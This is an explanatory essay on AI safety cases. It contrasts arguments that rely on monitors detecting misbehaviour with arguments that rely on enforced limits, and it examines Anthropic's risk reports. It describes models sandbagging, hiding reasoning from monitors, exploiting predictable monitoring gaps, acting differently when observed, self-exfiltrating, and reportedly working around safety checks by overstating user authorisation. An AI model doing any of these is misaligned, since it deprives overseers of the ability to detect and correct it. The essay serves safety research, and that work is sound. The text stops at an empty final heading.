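# Detection and procedure as foundations for AI safety arguments

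## What does it mean to rest a safety argument on detection or on procedure?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have written safety cases for decades, and since 2024 researchers have been adapting the practice to the most capable AI models. A safety case for an AI model can rest on detection, meaning that people would notice bad behavior in time to stop it. It can also rest on procedure, meaning that enforced limits keep the harm small whatever the model does. The two approaches require different evidence and fail in different ways.

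### Safety cases

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as test results or design documents. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and it is the part most easily left out. Good test results do not make a safety case until someone explains why they make the claim likely.

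*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a very exact claim, that the yearly chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The paper also requires a safety case to state its scope, including its assumptions about who will use the system, how they will use it, and how well the safeguards work. The case lapses when an assumption stops being true. In the paper's sketch, the developer allows for a certain amount of improvement in the model's abilities after release, and has to write a new case once the model exceeds it.

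Safety cases began in Britain, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, in the UK nuclear industry. Until then, assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had meant following design rules for particular products. According to Buhl and colleagues, after a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not push developers to examine the safety of the whole system. Under a safety case, a system counts as unsafe until its developer argues convincingly that it is safe. Critics of safety cases say they can give false assurance. There is little empirical evidence on whether they work, though most practitioners think they do.

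Feakins and colleagues argue more pointedly that too many of the AI versions rest on the developer having looked for problems at deployment and found none. Aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and a test flight that does not end in a crash is only one piece of the evidence. They propose gathering evidence over a system's whole life, from design to retirement. This is a broader demand than adding limits, but their complaint applies directly to detection, because how reassuring it is to find nothing depends on how good the search was.

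### A payments agent

To compare the two kinds of support, suppose a small company uses an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks through software tools) to handle its supplier invoices. About 200 arrive each month, worth about €40,000 in total. The agent reads each invoice and proposes a payment. It can also request changes to the bank details the company holds for a supplier. A separate payment service, which is ordinary software with no AI, moves the money.

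The harm to worry about is the agent sending money to the wrong account. It might misread an invoice or pursue an aim its makers never intended. It might also follow a prompt injection, which is text planted in material a model reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. Here, that text could be in an invoice from a stranger.

Suppose the company wants to claim that payments proposed by the agent will never lose it more than €50,000 in a month. It could support this claim by installing a monitor, meaning a person or program that examines the agent's actions or reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, and stopping the agent when the monitor finds any. Or it could have the payment service refuse any payment that would take the agent's total for the month above €50,000.

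### The two logical forms

| | Detection | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the argument | If the model acted badly, we would notice in time. | For every action the model could take, the outcome stays within a stated bound, provided the enforcement mechanism holds. |
| Payments agent | The monitor flags a fraudulent proposal and staff stop it before the money is gone. | The payment service refuses everything above the monthly cap. |
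| Evidence needed | How often the monitor misses harmful actions, and how fast staff respond. | Whether the cap covers every route to the money, and whether anything can get round it or change it. |

A safety argument rests on detection if its conclusion fails when bad behaviour can go unnoticed. Its quality depends on the miss rate, which is the share of harmful actions that a monitor or approver lets pass, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless actions that a monitor flags. Suppose 5 of the 200 payments the agent proposes in a bad month are harmful, and the monitor has a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. It catches four of the five harmful payments and also flags about four harmless ones. In a month with no harmful proposals, it still raises about four alarms, all false, and staff who see mostly false alarms have a reason to check them less carefully.

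The words "in time" carry a good deal of weight too. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, show how to put a number on them. Assume that a developer withdraws all its AI systems as soon as it catches one clear attempt to cause a catastrophe. Each attempt succeeds with probability s, ends in capture with probability c, or fails without anyone noticing. If the attempts are independent and keep coming, the chance that one succeeds before the developer catches any is

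s / (s + c)

With s at 1% and c at 9%, that chance is 10%, ten times the risk of a single attempt. A better monitor that doubles c would lower it to about 5%, and so would a tighter limit that halves s, so the two improvements are worth the same in this simple model. Clymer and colleagues warn that real attempts would not be independent, since a system that fails unnoticed may learn something about the safeguards and do better next time.

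A procedural argument bounds harm by enforced limits, whatever the model intends and whether or not anyone notices. It can be written as

harm(a) ≤ B for every action a in A, provided M holds

where A is the set of everything the system would let the model do, B is the bound and M is the enforcement mechanism: the software, hardware or people that make the limit hold. In the example B is €50,000 and M is the payment service. Nothing in the formula refers to the model's motives, and nobody has to judge which payments are bad. A lower miss rate would catch more fraud, but the cap stands at €50,000 if the monitor misses all of it.

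Buhl and colleagues require any safety case to make a claim about outcomes. The procedural claim above meets this requirement because it is about how much money can go missing. The word "procedure" might wrongly suggest that a developer can call its system safe just because it followed all the proper steps.

The forms also differ in how the evidence supports the conclusion. Lee and colleagues give an example of deductive reasoning: an AI system with no external network access cannot send sensitive data out. If the premise is true, no further testing of the model is needed. They add that such reasoning requires stable premises and is rarely enough for behaviour that emerges unpredictably. Detection usually relies on induction from the cases a monitor caught in tests to the ones it will meet in use, so its conclusions are only as reliable as the tests' coverage. Detection also has to keep working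 after release. Of the 112 studies Lee and colleagues reviewed, a tenth or fewer tied their safety claims to monitoring in operation.

### Where the trust goes

Limits do not remove the need for trust. They move it from the model to the enforcement mechanism, and to whoever chose the bound.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that when safety engineers can offer only weak assurance for one component, they generally add another to compensate, such as a "guard" that checks the system as it runs and that they can assure strongly. Nuclear plants, for example, have limits on pressure, temperature and flow, called protection envelopes, so operators don't need to sense the core in detail. This approach is attractive for AI because nobody can yet tell from a large model's internals what it will do next, but an ordinary engineer can check a program that adds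 up payments and compares the sum with a cap.

Trusting whoever chose the bound is harder. Bloomfield and Rushby report that all accidents of modern aircraft have come from safety requirements that missed or misjudged a hazard, and none from a failure to verify that the system met those requirements. Their example is the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, where the requirements for the MCAS flight-control software did not deal with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single sensor. Aviation achieved its verification record through slow and expensive checking, so a company with an off-the-shelf payment service should not assume that its own verification is as reliable. Its requirements can also miss or misjudge a hazard, as aviation's have.

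The payments agent has this kind of gap. The cap counts only payments that the agent proposes, but the agent can also request changes to bank details. If a change goes through, a clerk may later pay a large, genuine invoice into the wrong account, and the cap won't count that payment. The payment service has worked as designed, and the claim about the agent's own payments is still true. But it was the wrong claim, because whoever wrote it left out the agent's ability to request these changes.

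### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort AI safety arguments into four kinds, which they explain by asking why a robber will not steal a diamond. Theirs is the best-known classification, and it does not match the distinction between detection and procedure.

- **Inability:** the robber is an infant who cannot walk. The AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
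- **Control:** the robber is in jail. The system might be capable of serious harm, but the measures around it stand in the way.
- **Trustworthiness:** the robber is firmly committed to obeying the law. The system could do harm and would not.
- **Deference:** the owner hires a security service and takes the manager's word that the diamond is safe. Here the manager is an AI adviser that people have found credible.

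The distinction is clearest in control, a category that includes both kinds of support. Clymer and colleagues list isolation, a limit that confines the system to a sandbox, alongside monitoring, a form of detection in which "watchdog" models check what other models read and write. Their definition of isolation also includes detection, since the sandboxed system reaches the world only through a few "well-monitored channels".

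An argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability can depend on detection, even though it seems at first to need neither detection nor procedure. Testers choose safer tasks that stand in for the dangerous one, train the model to do them, and see whether it still fails. The model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, and if the testers don't notice, their conclusion no longer holds. This concern fades when the model is far enough from having the dangerous ability, as with GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that nobody needs to check for sandbagging.

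Trustworthiness arguments depend on detection more explicitly. Their evidence that a model will behave well in use is that it behaved well in tests, but a model that behaves well until it sees a real opportunity to misbehave would also pass. Deference depends on detection too, because someone must first show that the adviser is trustworthy. Clymer and colleagues say that the reliability of a watchdog model also needs its own trustworthiness argument.

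So procedure appears in the scheme mainly as isolation and similar restrictions. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely mostly on inability at first, then on control, then on trustworthiness, and finally on deference. If they are right, safety arguments will depend more on detection as models become more capable, unless developers deliberately base more of their case on limits.

### Preventive and detective controls

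Auditors make a related distinction between preventive and detective controls. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, defines both in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), its rules for agencies' internal checks. A preventive control is meant to avoid an unintended event before it occurs. A detective control is meant to discover the event afterwards and correct it promptly, so its value depends on how quickly somebody acts. Agencies are to consider preventive controls first, since these are generally more cost-effective and work well against fraud and improper payments. If an agency cannot put a preventive control in place, it has to strengthen and speed up its detective controls.

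Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, draw a similar distinction for AI. They use "control" to mean preventing failures, and "oversight" to mean detecting failures, repairing them or creating incentives to avoid future ones. They point out that prevention requires either limits defined in advance or a human who decides in the moment what to allow.

GAO's distinction is about timing, so a preventive control is not necessarily procedural. A monitor that holds suspicious payments until an accountant has looked at them is preventive because it acts before the money moves. But it holds only the payments it identifies as suspicious, so an argument that relies on it is detection-based. The monthly cap is also preventive, but it does not have to tell a good payment from a bad one. A human approver is harder to classify, because the payment service can enforce the rule that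 no payment leaves without approval, but the approval is only as reliable as the approver's ability to spot a bad payment.

Some limits need their own detector. Lee and colleagues describe claims that a system is safe within a tested operating range and moves to a safe state, for instance by halting, when something detects that it has left that range. Such a limit fails if its detector fails, but detecting that a measured value has crossed a threshold is far easier than detecting that an agent intends harm.

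### Enforced limits and written rules

The company could also instruct the agent never to propose more than €50,000 of payments in a month, perhaps in exactly the same words as the payment service's rule. But the instruction works only if the model follows it, so a safety argument that depends on the instruction depends on the model being trustworthy. A limit is enforced when the forbidden action fails whether or not the model cooperates.

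Workplace safety has long ranked measures on a similar basis. The *Hierarchy of Controls* from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) lists five levels, from most to least effective: eliminating the hazard, substituting something safer, installing engineered barriers, setting rules for how people work, and providing protective equipment. The top three are more effective because they work without much human interaction. The best engineered barriers also stop users from modifying or interfering with them, whereas rules and protective equipment require constant effort from workers and their supervisors.

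For the payments agent, elimination would mean taking away its ability to request changes to bank details. The cap in the payment service is an engineered barrier, and the sentence in the instructions is a rule about how to work. Unlike a solvent in the factory, an AI agent might in effect search for gaps in a barrier, either because it is working hard at a task or because an outsider is steering it. Barriers still rank above rules, since a rule depends even more on the agent's goodwill, but barriers may need to be stronger for agents than for solvents.

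Researchers disagree about how to classify instructions. Manheim and Homewood count both a model's training and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before any task) as control, because both act before or during use. Lee and colleagues instead classify by location, so a refusal the model learned in training is a property of the model, while the same refusal carried out by a filter or wrapper around the model is an external control. Their distinction is more useful for a procedural argument, but being outside the model is not quite enough, because a filter that tries to recognise harmful requests is still a detector and has a miss rate. The practical test is what happens when the agent proposes the payment that would break the cap. The payment goes through if the cap is only an instruction, but the agent gets an error message if the payment service enforces the cap.

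## How do published AI safety arguments rely on detection?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published arguments since 2025 about whether its own models might work against it. The longest is the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), which is 186 pages long and has a cut-off date of 15 July 2026. The report's section on misalignment comes close to a safety case. In it, Anthropic lists the models covered, defines the risk, makes eight numbered claims and gives evidence for each. Most of that evidence depends on detection.

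### What Anthropic counts as risk

Anthropic worries about models that do important work inside powerful organisations. A model that writes much of a company's code could tamper with the company's systems or decisions in ways that make a catastrophe more likely later. Anthropic lists eight pathways:

1. holding back effort across safety research in general (diffuse sandbagging)
2. undermining particular pieces of safety research
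3. leaving backdoors in code for a future misaligned model to use
4. poisoning the data that will train future models
5. copying itself out of the company and operating on its own (self-exfiltration)
6. running inside the company's systems without permission or supervision (rogue internal deployment)
7. undermining research at other large AI developers
8. undermining decisions in major governments

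Few of these pathways would look like an accident at the time. If a model fudges a safety experiment, the harm comes months later, when someone relies on the result. This also makes the pathways hard to address with a procedural argument. The company in the payments example could cap its losses at €50,000 a month because a payment service can add up payments, but no software can measure how misleading a set of experiments is.

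Anthropic defines the risk as the catastrophic harm to expect, after safeguards, from "misaligned computations" in Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model that only Anthropic's staff use. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it, for instance as unethical, illegal or contrary to the constitution Anthropic has written for Claude. It counts even if nobody can observe it, so the definition includes scheming that leaves no trace in what the model writes. Much of the evidence, however, consists of what people and monitors saw or didn't see.

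Anthropic then sorts misalignment into three kinds. Some is known, because Anthropic has reason to think it exists. The unknown kind could be pervasive, meaning that it affects a broad range of inputs and should turn up in training or testing. It could also be context-dependent, with triggers narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind,

risk = chance that it occurs × harm to expect if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop

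and the total is the sum of the three. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that this is true by definition and useful only to someone who can measure the factors. He also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is the milder sort, since the context might be the model's confidence that it is not in a test.

### Eight claims, and the one that supports the others

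Anthropic's claims supply the factors in that sum. The right-hand column below shows what would happen to each claim if the first were false.

| Claim | Main support | If models do have strong covert capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. | Tests of how well models hide reasoning and actions | False |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low. | The misbehaviour seen so far mostly served the task at hand | Weaker, since the worst behaviour may be what nobody saw |
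| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. | No sign of it in earlier models or in alignment tests; Anthropic's experience of training | Mostly fails, since a model could have hidden the signs |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low. | Similar evidence, and the difficulty of carrying out a whole pathway | Mostly fails, and the pathways become easier |
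| 5. Safeguards will likely stop catastrophic harm from known and context-dependent misalignment. | Someone would notice repeated attempts | Fails where someone has to notice |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to stop catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. | Some chance of catching it even then | Fails for the same reason |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient. | Anthropic's own search for further pathways | Largely a separate question |
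| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. | Evading the safeguards is hard, and few people would have a motive | Only the point about motive survives intact |

Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to intentionally undermine the oversight its developer relies on. Its evidence for Claim 1 is that models struggle with several skills this would require: reasoning without showing it, keeping things out of their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers), disguising their actions, and misbehaving only on selected occasions. This evidence comes from tests, and a model with strong covert capabilities could deliberately underperform on them, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also accepts that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 did.

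Finding no sign of misalignment is strong evidence of safety only if the tests would probably have detected a misaligned model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a training process has produced a badly misaligned model, and a year of testing and monitoring finds nothing. If such a model would go undetected only one time in ten, the chance that Anthropic has one falls to about 1%. If it would go undetected nine times in ten, the chance falls only to about 9%.

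Claim 6 is the hardest to defend on these terms. Mowshowitz rejects it because misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown has by definition gone unnoticed, and people rarely fix problems they haven't noticed. This situation would arise only if Anthropic were also wrong about many other things. But Anthropic claims only that it is "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm, and it relies much more on Claim 3, that the situation is very unlikely to arise.

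The premise about hiding has become more prominent over the year. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) made four general claims about Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. The third was that the model could not undermine its alignment tests. By August, a broader version of this claim was listed first.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), written in April about Claude Mythos Preview, came between the two and has a simpler structure. To cause harm, a model must attempt something and succeed. Anthropic therefore assessed the model's alignment separately from its own monitoring and security, and called these the two pillars of its estimate. But it used tests of covert capabilities as evidence for both. If those tests are wrong, both pillars weaken together. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards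 at once.

Some of the other support was getting weaker too. Anthropic had long argued that each new model resembles the last, and that earlier models had shown no warning signs in heavy use. In April it gave this argument less weight, because Mythos Preview had improved on Opus 4.6 by more than earlier models had improved on their predecessors. Anthropic had also deliberately tried to train misaligned models, and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce subtle or coherent misalignment. But those experiments used much weaker models, which Anthropic said significantly limited its confidence that the result applied to Mythos Preview.

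### How Anthropic expects to catch a harmful model

Claim 5.1 describes how the catching would work. It has a narrow scope: reversible harm from models in use inside Anthropic, caused by known or context-dependent misalignment, and excluding diffuse sandbagging. Within that scope the argument has four links:

1. A model that does harmful things will try several times.
2. Some of the attempts will fall on monitored surfaces, meaning places where Anthropic's monitors look.
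3. Anthropic will notice at least one of them.
4. Having noticed, it will stop the harm.

Each link depends on the previous one, so the probabilities multiply. If each of the four links held 90% of the time, the whole chain would hold about 66% of the time. For the conclusion to be "likely", each link has to be very likely.

**Repeated attempts.** The first link is plausible for a disposition that many running copies of a model share, because whatever triggers it in one copy will probably trigger it in others. It is less plausible for a model that can wait. In April, Anthropic conceded that a misaligned model might decide it could not risk discovery, and then do nothing, or do only things that would go unnoticed for months. It thought this very unlikely for any model up to the level of Opus 4.6, because a model heading that way should have slipped up at some point and given a warning. Mowshowitz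 is less sure. He expects capable models to start misbehaving well after they become able to, because people with only one chance often wait until they are cornered or nearly certain of success.

The first link also offers little protection against an act that needs to succeed only once. In its pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) was strongly reassured about harms that would require a model to evade detection for a long time, but less so about one-off actions. The simple model of repeated attempts in *Safety Cases* has the same limitation.

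Anthropic's main monitoring system uses Claude models to read logs after the fact. According to the description Mowshowitz relays, one monitor reads model output from most internal users and fully covers the most common agent software. A second monitor also reads the prompts. For common coding agents, it reads a quarter of the steps in which a model might do something with a real impact, and it samples much less elsewhere. Anthropic does not monitor some non-coding use, but it logs most of it.

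Partial coverage is fine for catching a model that misbehaves at random. But Anthropic thinks a model with enough awareness of its situation could, in principle, predict some of the gaps. When the company asked Mythos 5, Model 2 and earlier models to guess the most important weaknesses, they didn't name the ones it had in mind. This is mildly reassuring, but only if the models were trying. Mowshowitz would give every output a small random chance of review, however harmless it looks, so that the model could never count on any kind of activity going unreviewed.

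The monitors look for behaviour such as deceiving the user, sabotaging the assigned task, weakening security and interfering with the monitors. A second stage filters out common false alarms, and researchers read roughly 50 of the remaining cases a week. The system relies heavily on the chain of thought, so it catches a model much more easily when the model reasons honestly there. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported weak evidence that the new model may be harder to monitor.

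There is also a practical reason to doubt this link. Mowshowitz asks how sure Anthropic can be that it would notice, given that its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests and the company found out only in a later review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the review also missed some relevant transcripts and a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, which is fairly good evidence that its logs don't hide many more such incidents. But the scan doesn't solve the problem of late detection, because discovering harm months later helps only if the harm can still be reversed.

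The last link, stopping the harm, assumes that Anthropic would recognise what it had found. Mowshowitz objects that the company already detects some misaligned behaviour and tolerates it, so the dangerous kind would have to look different before anyone treated it as an emergency. The September system card gives examples of the ordinary kind. Monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety checks to finish a user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic found no sign of an independent goal behind it. Anthropic may well be right, but a reviewer who sees a model bypass a check can then assume that it was only trying to finish its task.

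Anthropic argues separately for the cases that Claim 5.1 leaves out. It considers diffuse sandbagging unlikely to be catastrophic by itself and thinks there is some chance of catching it. Mowshowitz agrees about deliberate sandbagging, at least over time, but much less about a model that simply lacks motivation for safety work. Anthropic expects external use to cause less harm than internal use. On irreversible harm, it focuses on self-exfiltration and rogue internal deployment, and argues that it would probably detect either one and contain the damage. Mowshowitz finds this unconvincing and sees no reason to assume that an escaped Model 2 would do little harm. Preventive limits matter most here, because detecting an escape does not bring the model back.

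### The safeguards that block

Anthropic does have such limits, which it describes under the heading "blocking interventions." They include security for the model weights (the files that make up the model), sandboxes for training and testing, reviews of proposed code changes, and a combination of sandboxes and classifiers for models in internal use.

Only the weight security and the sandboxes are procedural under the previous section's definitions, since the classifiers and the code reviews are detection. Claude Opus 4.8 is currently the code reviewer, and Mowshowitz infers that people no longer do most of the company's internal code reviews.

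Anthropic does not rely heavily on the procedural part of its argument. On Mowshowitz's reading, it mostly assumes that a capable model could escape its internal sandboxes, and it acknowledges that someone might misconfigure one. Anthropic was more explicit in April, writing that Mythos Preview had the opportunity to take most of the actions in the pathways, and that "we cannot rely solely on limited affordances to rule out any of the pathways". Affordances are roughly what a system lets a model do. One firm limit was that Mythos Preview had no permission to manage access controls.

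Still, limits on access matter more in these arguments than the list of blocking interventions suggests. February's report covered eight pathways. April's covered six, leaving out harms inside other AI developers and inside governments. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to only a small set of customers, and judged that this reduced the risks from outside use enough to omit those two pathways. That step did not depend on a monitor catching anything. Anthropic similarly deployed Model 2 at first only in parts of the company with better controls. Both are examples of capability gating, which means withholding a tool, permission or model until a stated condition is met.

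Procedure also has an advantage over detection in handling honest mistakes, which Anthropic's threat model no longer covers. The February version included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but the April update and the August report both exclude "honest mistakes". Mowshowitz thinks this is a serious omission, because most of the harm in recent incidents at OpenAI was incidental to what the models were trying to do. A spending cap or a sandbox works the same way whether the model is scheming or careless, but a monitor that looks for bad intentions may miss carelessness.

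### From "very low" to "low"

In February Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible". In April it rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think the errors were dangerous at the time, but said the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

The August rating was "low", and Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes those incidents as a failure of operational security combined with two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

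None of the eight claims had been refuted. Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the older rating, but it moved to "low" because it trusted the arguments less. This seems the right response to discovering a problem late. A detection-based argument relies largely on no problems having been found, and the incidents had shown that problems could take months to discover.

Mowshowitz goes further, arguing that the total risk could hardly have been "very low" to begin with, because Claim 8 puts the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment at "low". He leans towards "medium", though he doubts that anyone has strict definitions of these words. A numerical limit like the one Buhl and colleagues sketched would at least have given critics a specific figure to dispute.

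### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can test the claim that Anthropic would notice a misbehaving model only if they can see the monitoring, the logs and a fair number of the cases that staff dismissed, whereas they can test a spending cap by trying to exceed it. Reviewers' access therefore limits how well they can assess these reports.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several published safety arguments. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts. When METR (2026) reviewed the report on Opus 4.6 in March, it used its own measurements of how long a task the model can complete, preliminary results from unreleased tests, and non-public evidence from Anthropic.

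In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had less information for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review. METR expects different terms in future.

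Anthropic also asked Claude to review the risk assessment and published its review. One of Claude's concerns was that training might have shaped models specifically to do well on the alignment tests. Mowshowitz shares this concern, because developers know what they will measure and are likely to optimize for it. He makes a related complaint about Claim 7. Anthropic designed its safeguards with the eight pathways in mind, so their success against those eight is weak evidence of how they would perform against a ninth that nobody thought of.

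### The case for relying on detection

Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave the clearest defence of this approach in *Putting up Bumpers* (2025). A child bowling for the first time will probably send the ball into the gutter, but with bumpers along the lane it will still hit some pins. Similarly, Bowman thinks developers may not know how to train a well-aligned model at the first attempt, but can build many largely independent ways to catch a badly aligned one, such as audits of the model's internals, adversarial testing and monitoring after release. When one of these gives a warning, the developer goes back to an earlier stage of training, changes something and tries again.

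Bowman proposes the strategy for early human-level systems, not as a solution for superintelligence. It assumes that at least one bumper will catch any dangerous misalignment. This is easier to believe than that any particular test is reliable, provided the bumpers fail independently. Strong covert capabilities would undermine that independence, since a model that can recognise a test and hide its reasoning might get past several bumpers in the same way.

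If a developer keeps retraining a model until the warnings stop, this may eliminate the misbehavior or only hide it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic will teach its models to obscure what they are doing if it feeds monitoring results back into training for anything short of a catastrophic alarm.

Even so, detection has two advantages over limits. It lets people give a model broad access, which is much of what makes the model useful for research. It also gives developers a chance to fix the underlying problem, whereas a misaligned model under strong limits is still misaligned and may one day work somewhere with weaker ones. To benefit from either advantage, a developer has to be willing to take a useful model out of service when something looks wrong. This can be temporary, as when OpenAI paused a long-running internal model in July 2026 and later restored it.

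## How far can detection be trusted when a model may hide its behaviour?

A 5% miss rate can be excellent or useless, depending on how many harmful actions it takes to do the damage. Suppose the payments agent proposes ten harmful payments in a year, and the monitor misses each one with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

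and the chance that all ten go unnoticed is

0.05^10 ≈ 1 in 10 trillion

This monitor is far from adequate if one fraudulent transfer could ruin the company, but a fraud that needs ten small transfers to all go unnoticed has almost no chance of succeeding.

The 40% figure assumes that staff block the payments they catch but leave the agent running, which might be reasonable if each payment came from a different forged invoice. If they shut the agent down at the first catch, money leaves only if the monitor misses the first attempt, which has a 5% chance of happening. Without the shutdown, the monitor would need a miss rate of about 0.5% to achieve the same result.

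Anthropic's Claim 5.1 assumes that a harmful model will try several times, and it relies on the extra chances of detection that repeated attempts give. That advantage doesn't apply to an escape that has to work only once.

### False alarms

A monitor that flags everything has a miss rate of zero, so the miss rate is only meaningful alongside the false-alarm rate. Suppose the company grows and its monitor now reads every step the agent takes, a million a year. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor would raise about 10,000 false alarms a year. Only the ten harmful actions would warrant an alarm, so roughly one alarm in a thousand would be real. Checking every alarm at ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours a year, which is a full-time job.

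People often judge a detector by its accuracy and forget how rare its target is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, with two intrusions that each affect ten records. Even a detector that never misses an intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At one in 1,000, only 2% are genuine. The miss rate matters much less here, since at the one-in-100,000 rate, 58% of alarms are still genuine when the detector misses 30% of intrusions.

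Axelsson knew of no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. Research on operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. Miss rates measured in tests usually leave out this loss of trust, because testers count a harmful action as caught once the monitor flags it, even if a tired employee would have dismissed the alarm.

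The absence of an alarm is also hard to interpret. In Axelsson's installation, almost every record without an alarm is harmless, but that would be true even without a detector, because almost all records are harmless. The payments company could truthfully report that 99.999% of its agent's actions were harmless, but its customers would learn nothing from this about how well the monitor works.

A second monitor can remove most of the false alarms, but it also lets more harmful actions through. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first, makes independent mistakes, and reviews everything the first one flags. The 10,000 false alarms fall to about 100. A harmful action is now caught only if both monitors flag it, so the combined miss rate rises to nearly 10%, and the chance that at least one of the ten harmful actions gets through rises from 40% to 64%.

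*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a different compromise. Acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, so the paper analyses policies that set how long to wait before responding. Waiting may be suitable for a suspicious user on a computer network, but it is less suitable for payments unless the company holds the money in the meantime.

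### When the model can tell that someone is watching

A monitor's measured miss rate is an average over the cases that testers tried. Suppose they tried twenty kinds of fraud equally often, and the monitor caught nineteen kinds every time and the twentieth never. Its miss rate would be 5%. The monitor will usually catch an agent that goes wrong at random. But an agent that has worked out which kind of fraud the monitor misses can use only that kind, which raises the miss rate to 100%.

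The possibility that the agent knows the blind spot raises the lowest risk estimates the most. If there is even a 1% chance that it does, the chance that all ten payments go unnoticed is about 1%, which is a hundred billion times higher than one in ten trillion. The same thing happens if the agent can tell when the monitor is running and misbehaves only when it isn't. Published control evaluations measure how well safeguards work against a model that tries to defeat them, and their results hold for the attacks the researchers tried.

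There is growing evidence that models can tell when they are being tested, which is usually called evaluation awareness. OpenAI says that its newer models often recognise safety tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Inconsistent data or an unrealistic response from a tool can give a test away, and the model may then give the answer its evaluators expect. OpenAI also monitors its models in training and internal use, and has auditing agents search for misbehaviour. Anthropic lists, as a limitation of its August argument, the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes.

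Training a model on descriptions of safety tests can distort its safety score. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes an experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues fine-tuned models on texts about evaluation procedures. Afterwards the models refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. Developers can do this unintentionally, because models train on internet text, which includes many papers and blog posts about AI testing. Großmann also cites a study by Kale and colleagues, who found that monitoring becomes less reliable when agents know someone is observing them.

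Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before release. Its tests showed that models sometimes behave differently when a monitor is present, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect than misbehaviour, because a model that holds back an ability looks like a model that lacks it. Testers can give the model a little extra training on the task and see whether its score jumps. A large jump suggests that the model was holding back, though it might instead have learned the ability from the extra training. A flat score is some reassurance, but only to the extent that the training would have drawn out a hidden ability.

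In *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, Google DeepMind researchers tested whether a model could hide its behaviour, rather than whether it was doing so. Their tests cover situational awareness (a model's ability to work out and use facts about its own deployment) and stealth (its ability to reason about oversight and get round it). They argue that a model that fails these tests is very unlikely to be able to scheme successfully, and they base a safety case for Gemini models on this argument.

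A model could fail these tests on purpose, as it could with Anthropic's tests of covert capabilities, but to do this well it would need some of the skills that the tests measure. So the argument is weakest for a model that has just acquired those skills, and a developer can't easily tell from the scores whether it has such a model.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), about one of the company's most capable models, discusses evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance together in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A model that hid what it knew about weapons might be released with weaker safeguards than it needs.

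### Written reasoning

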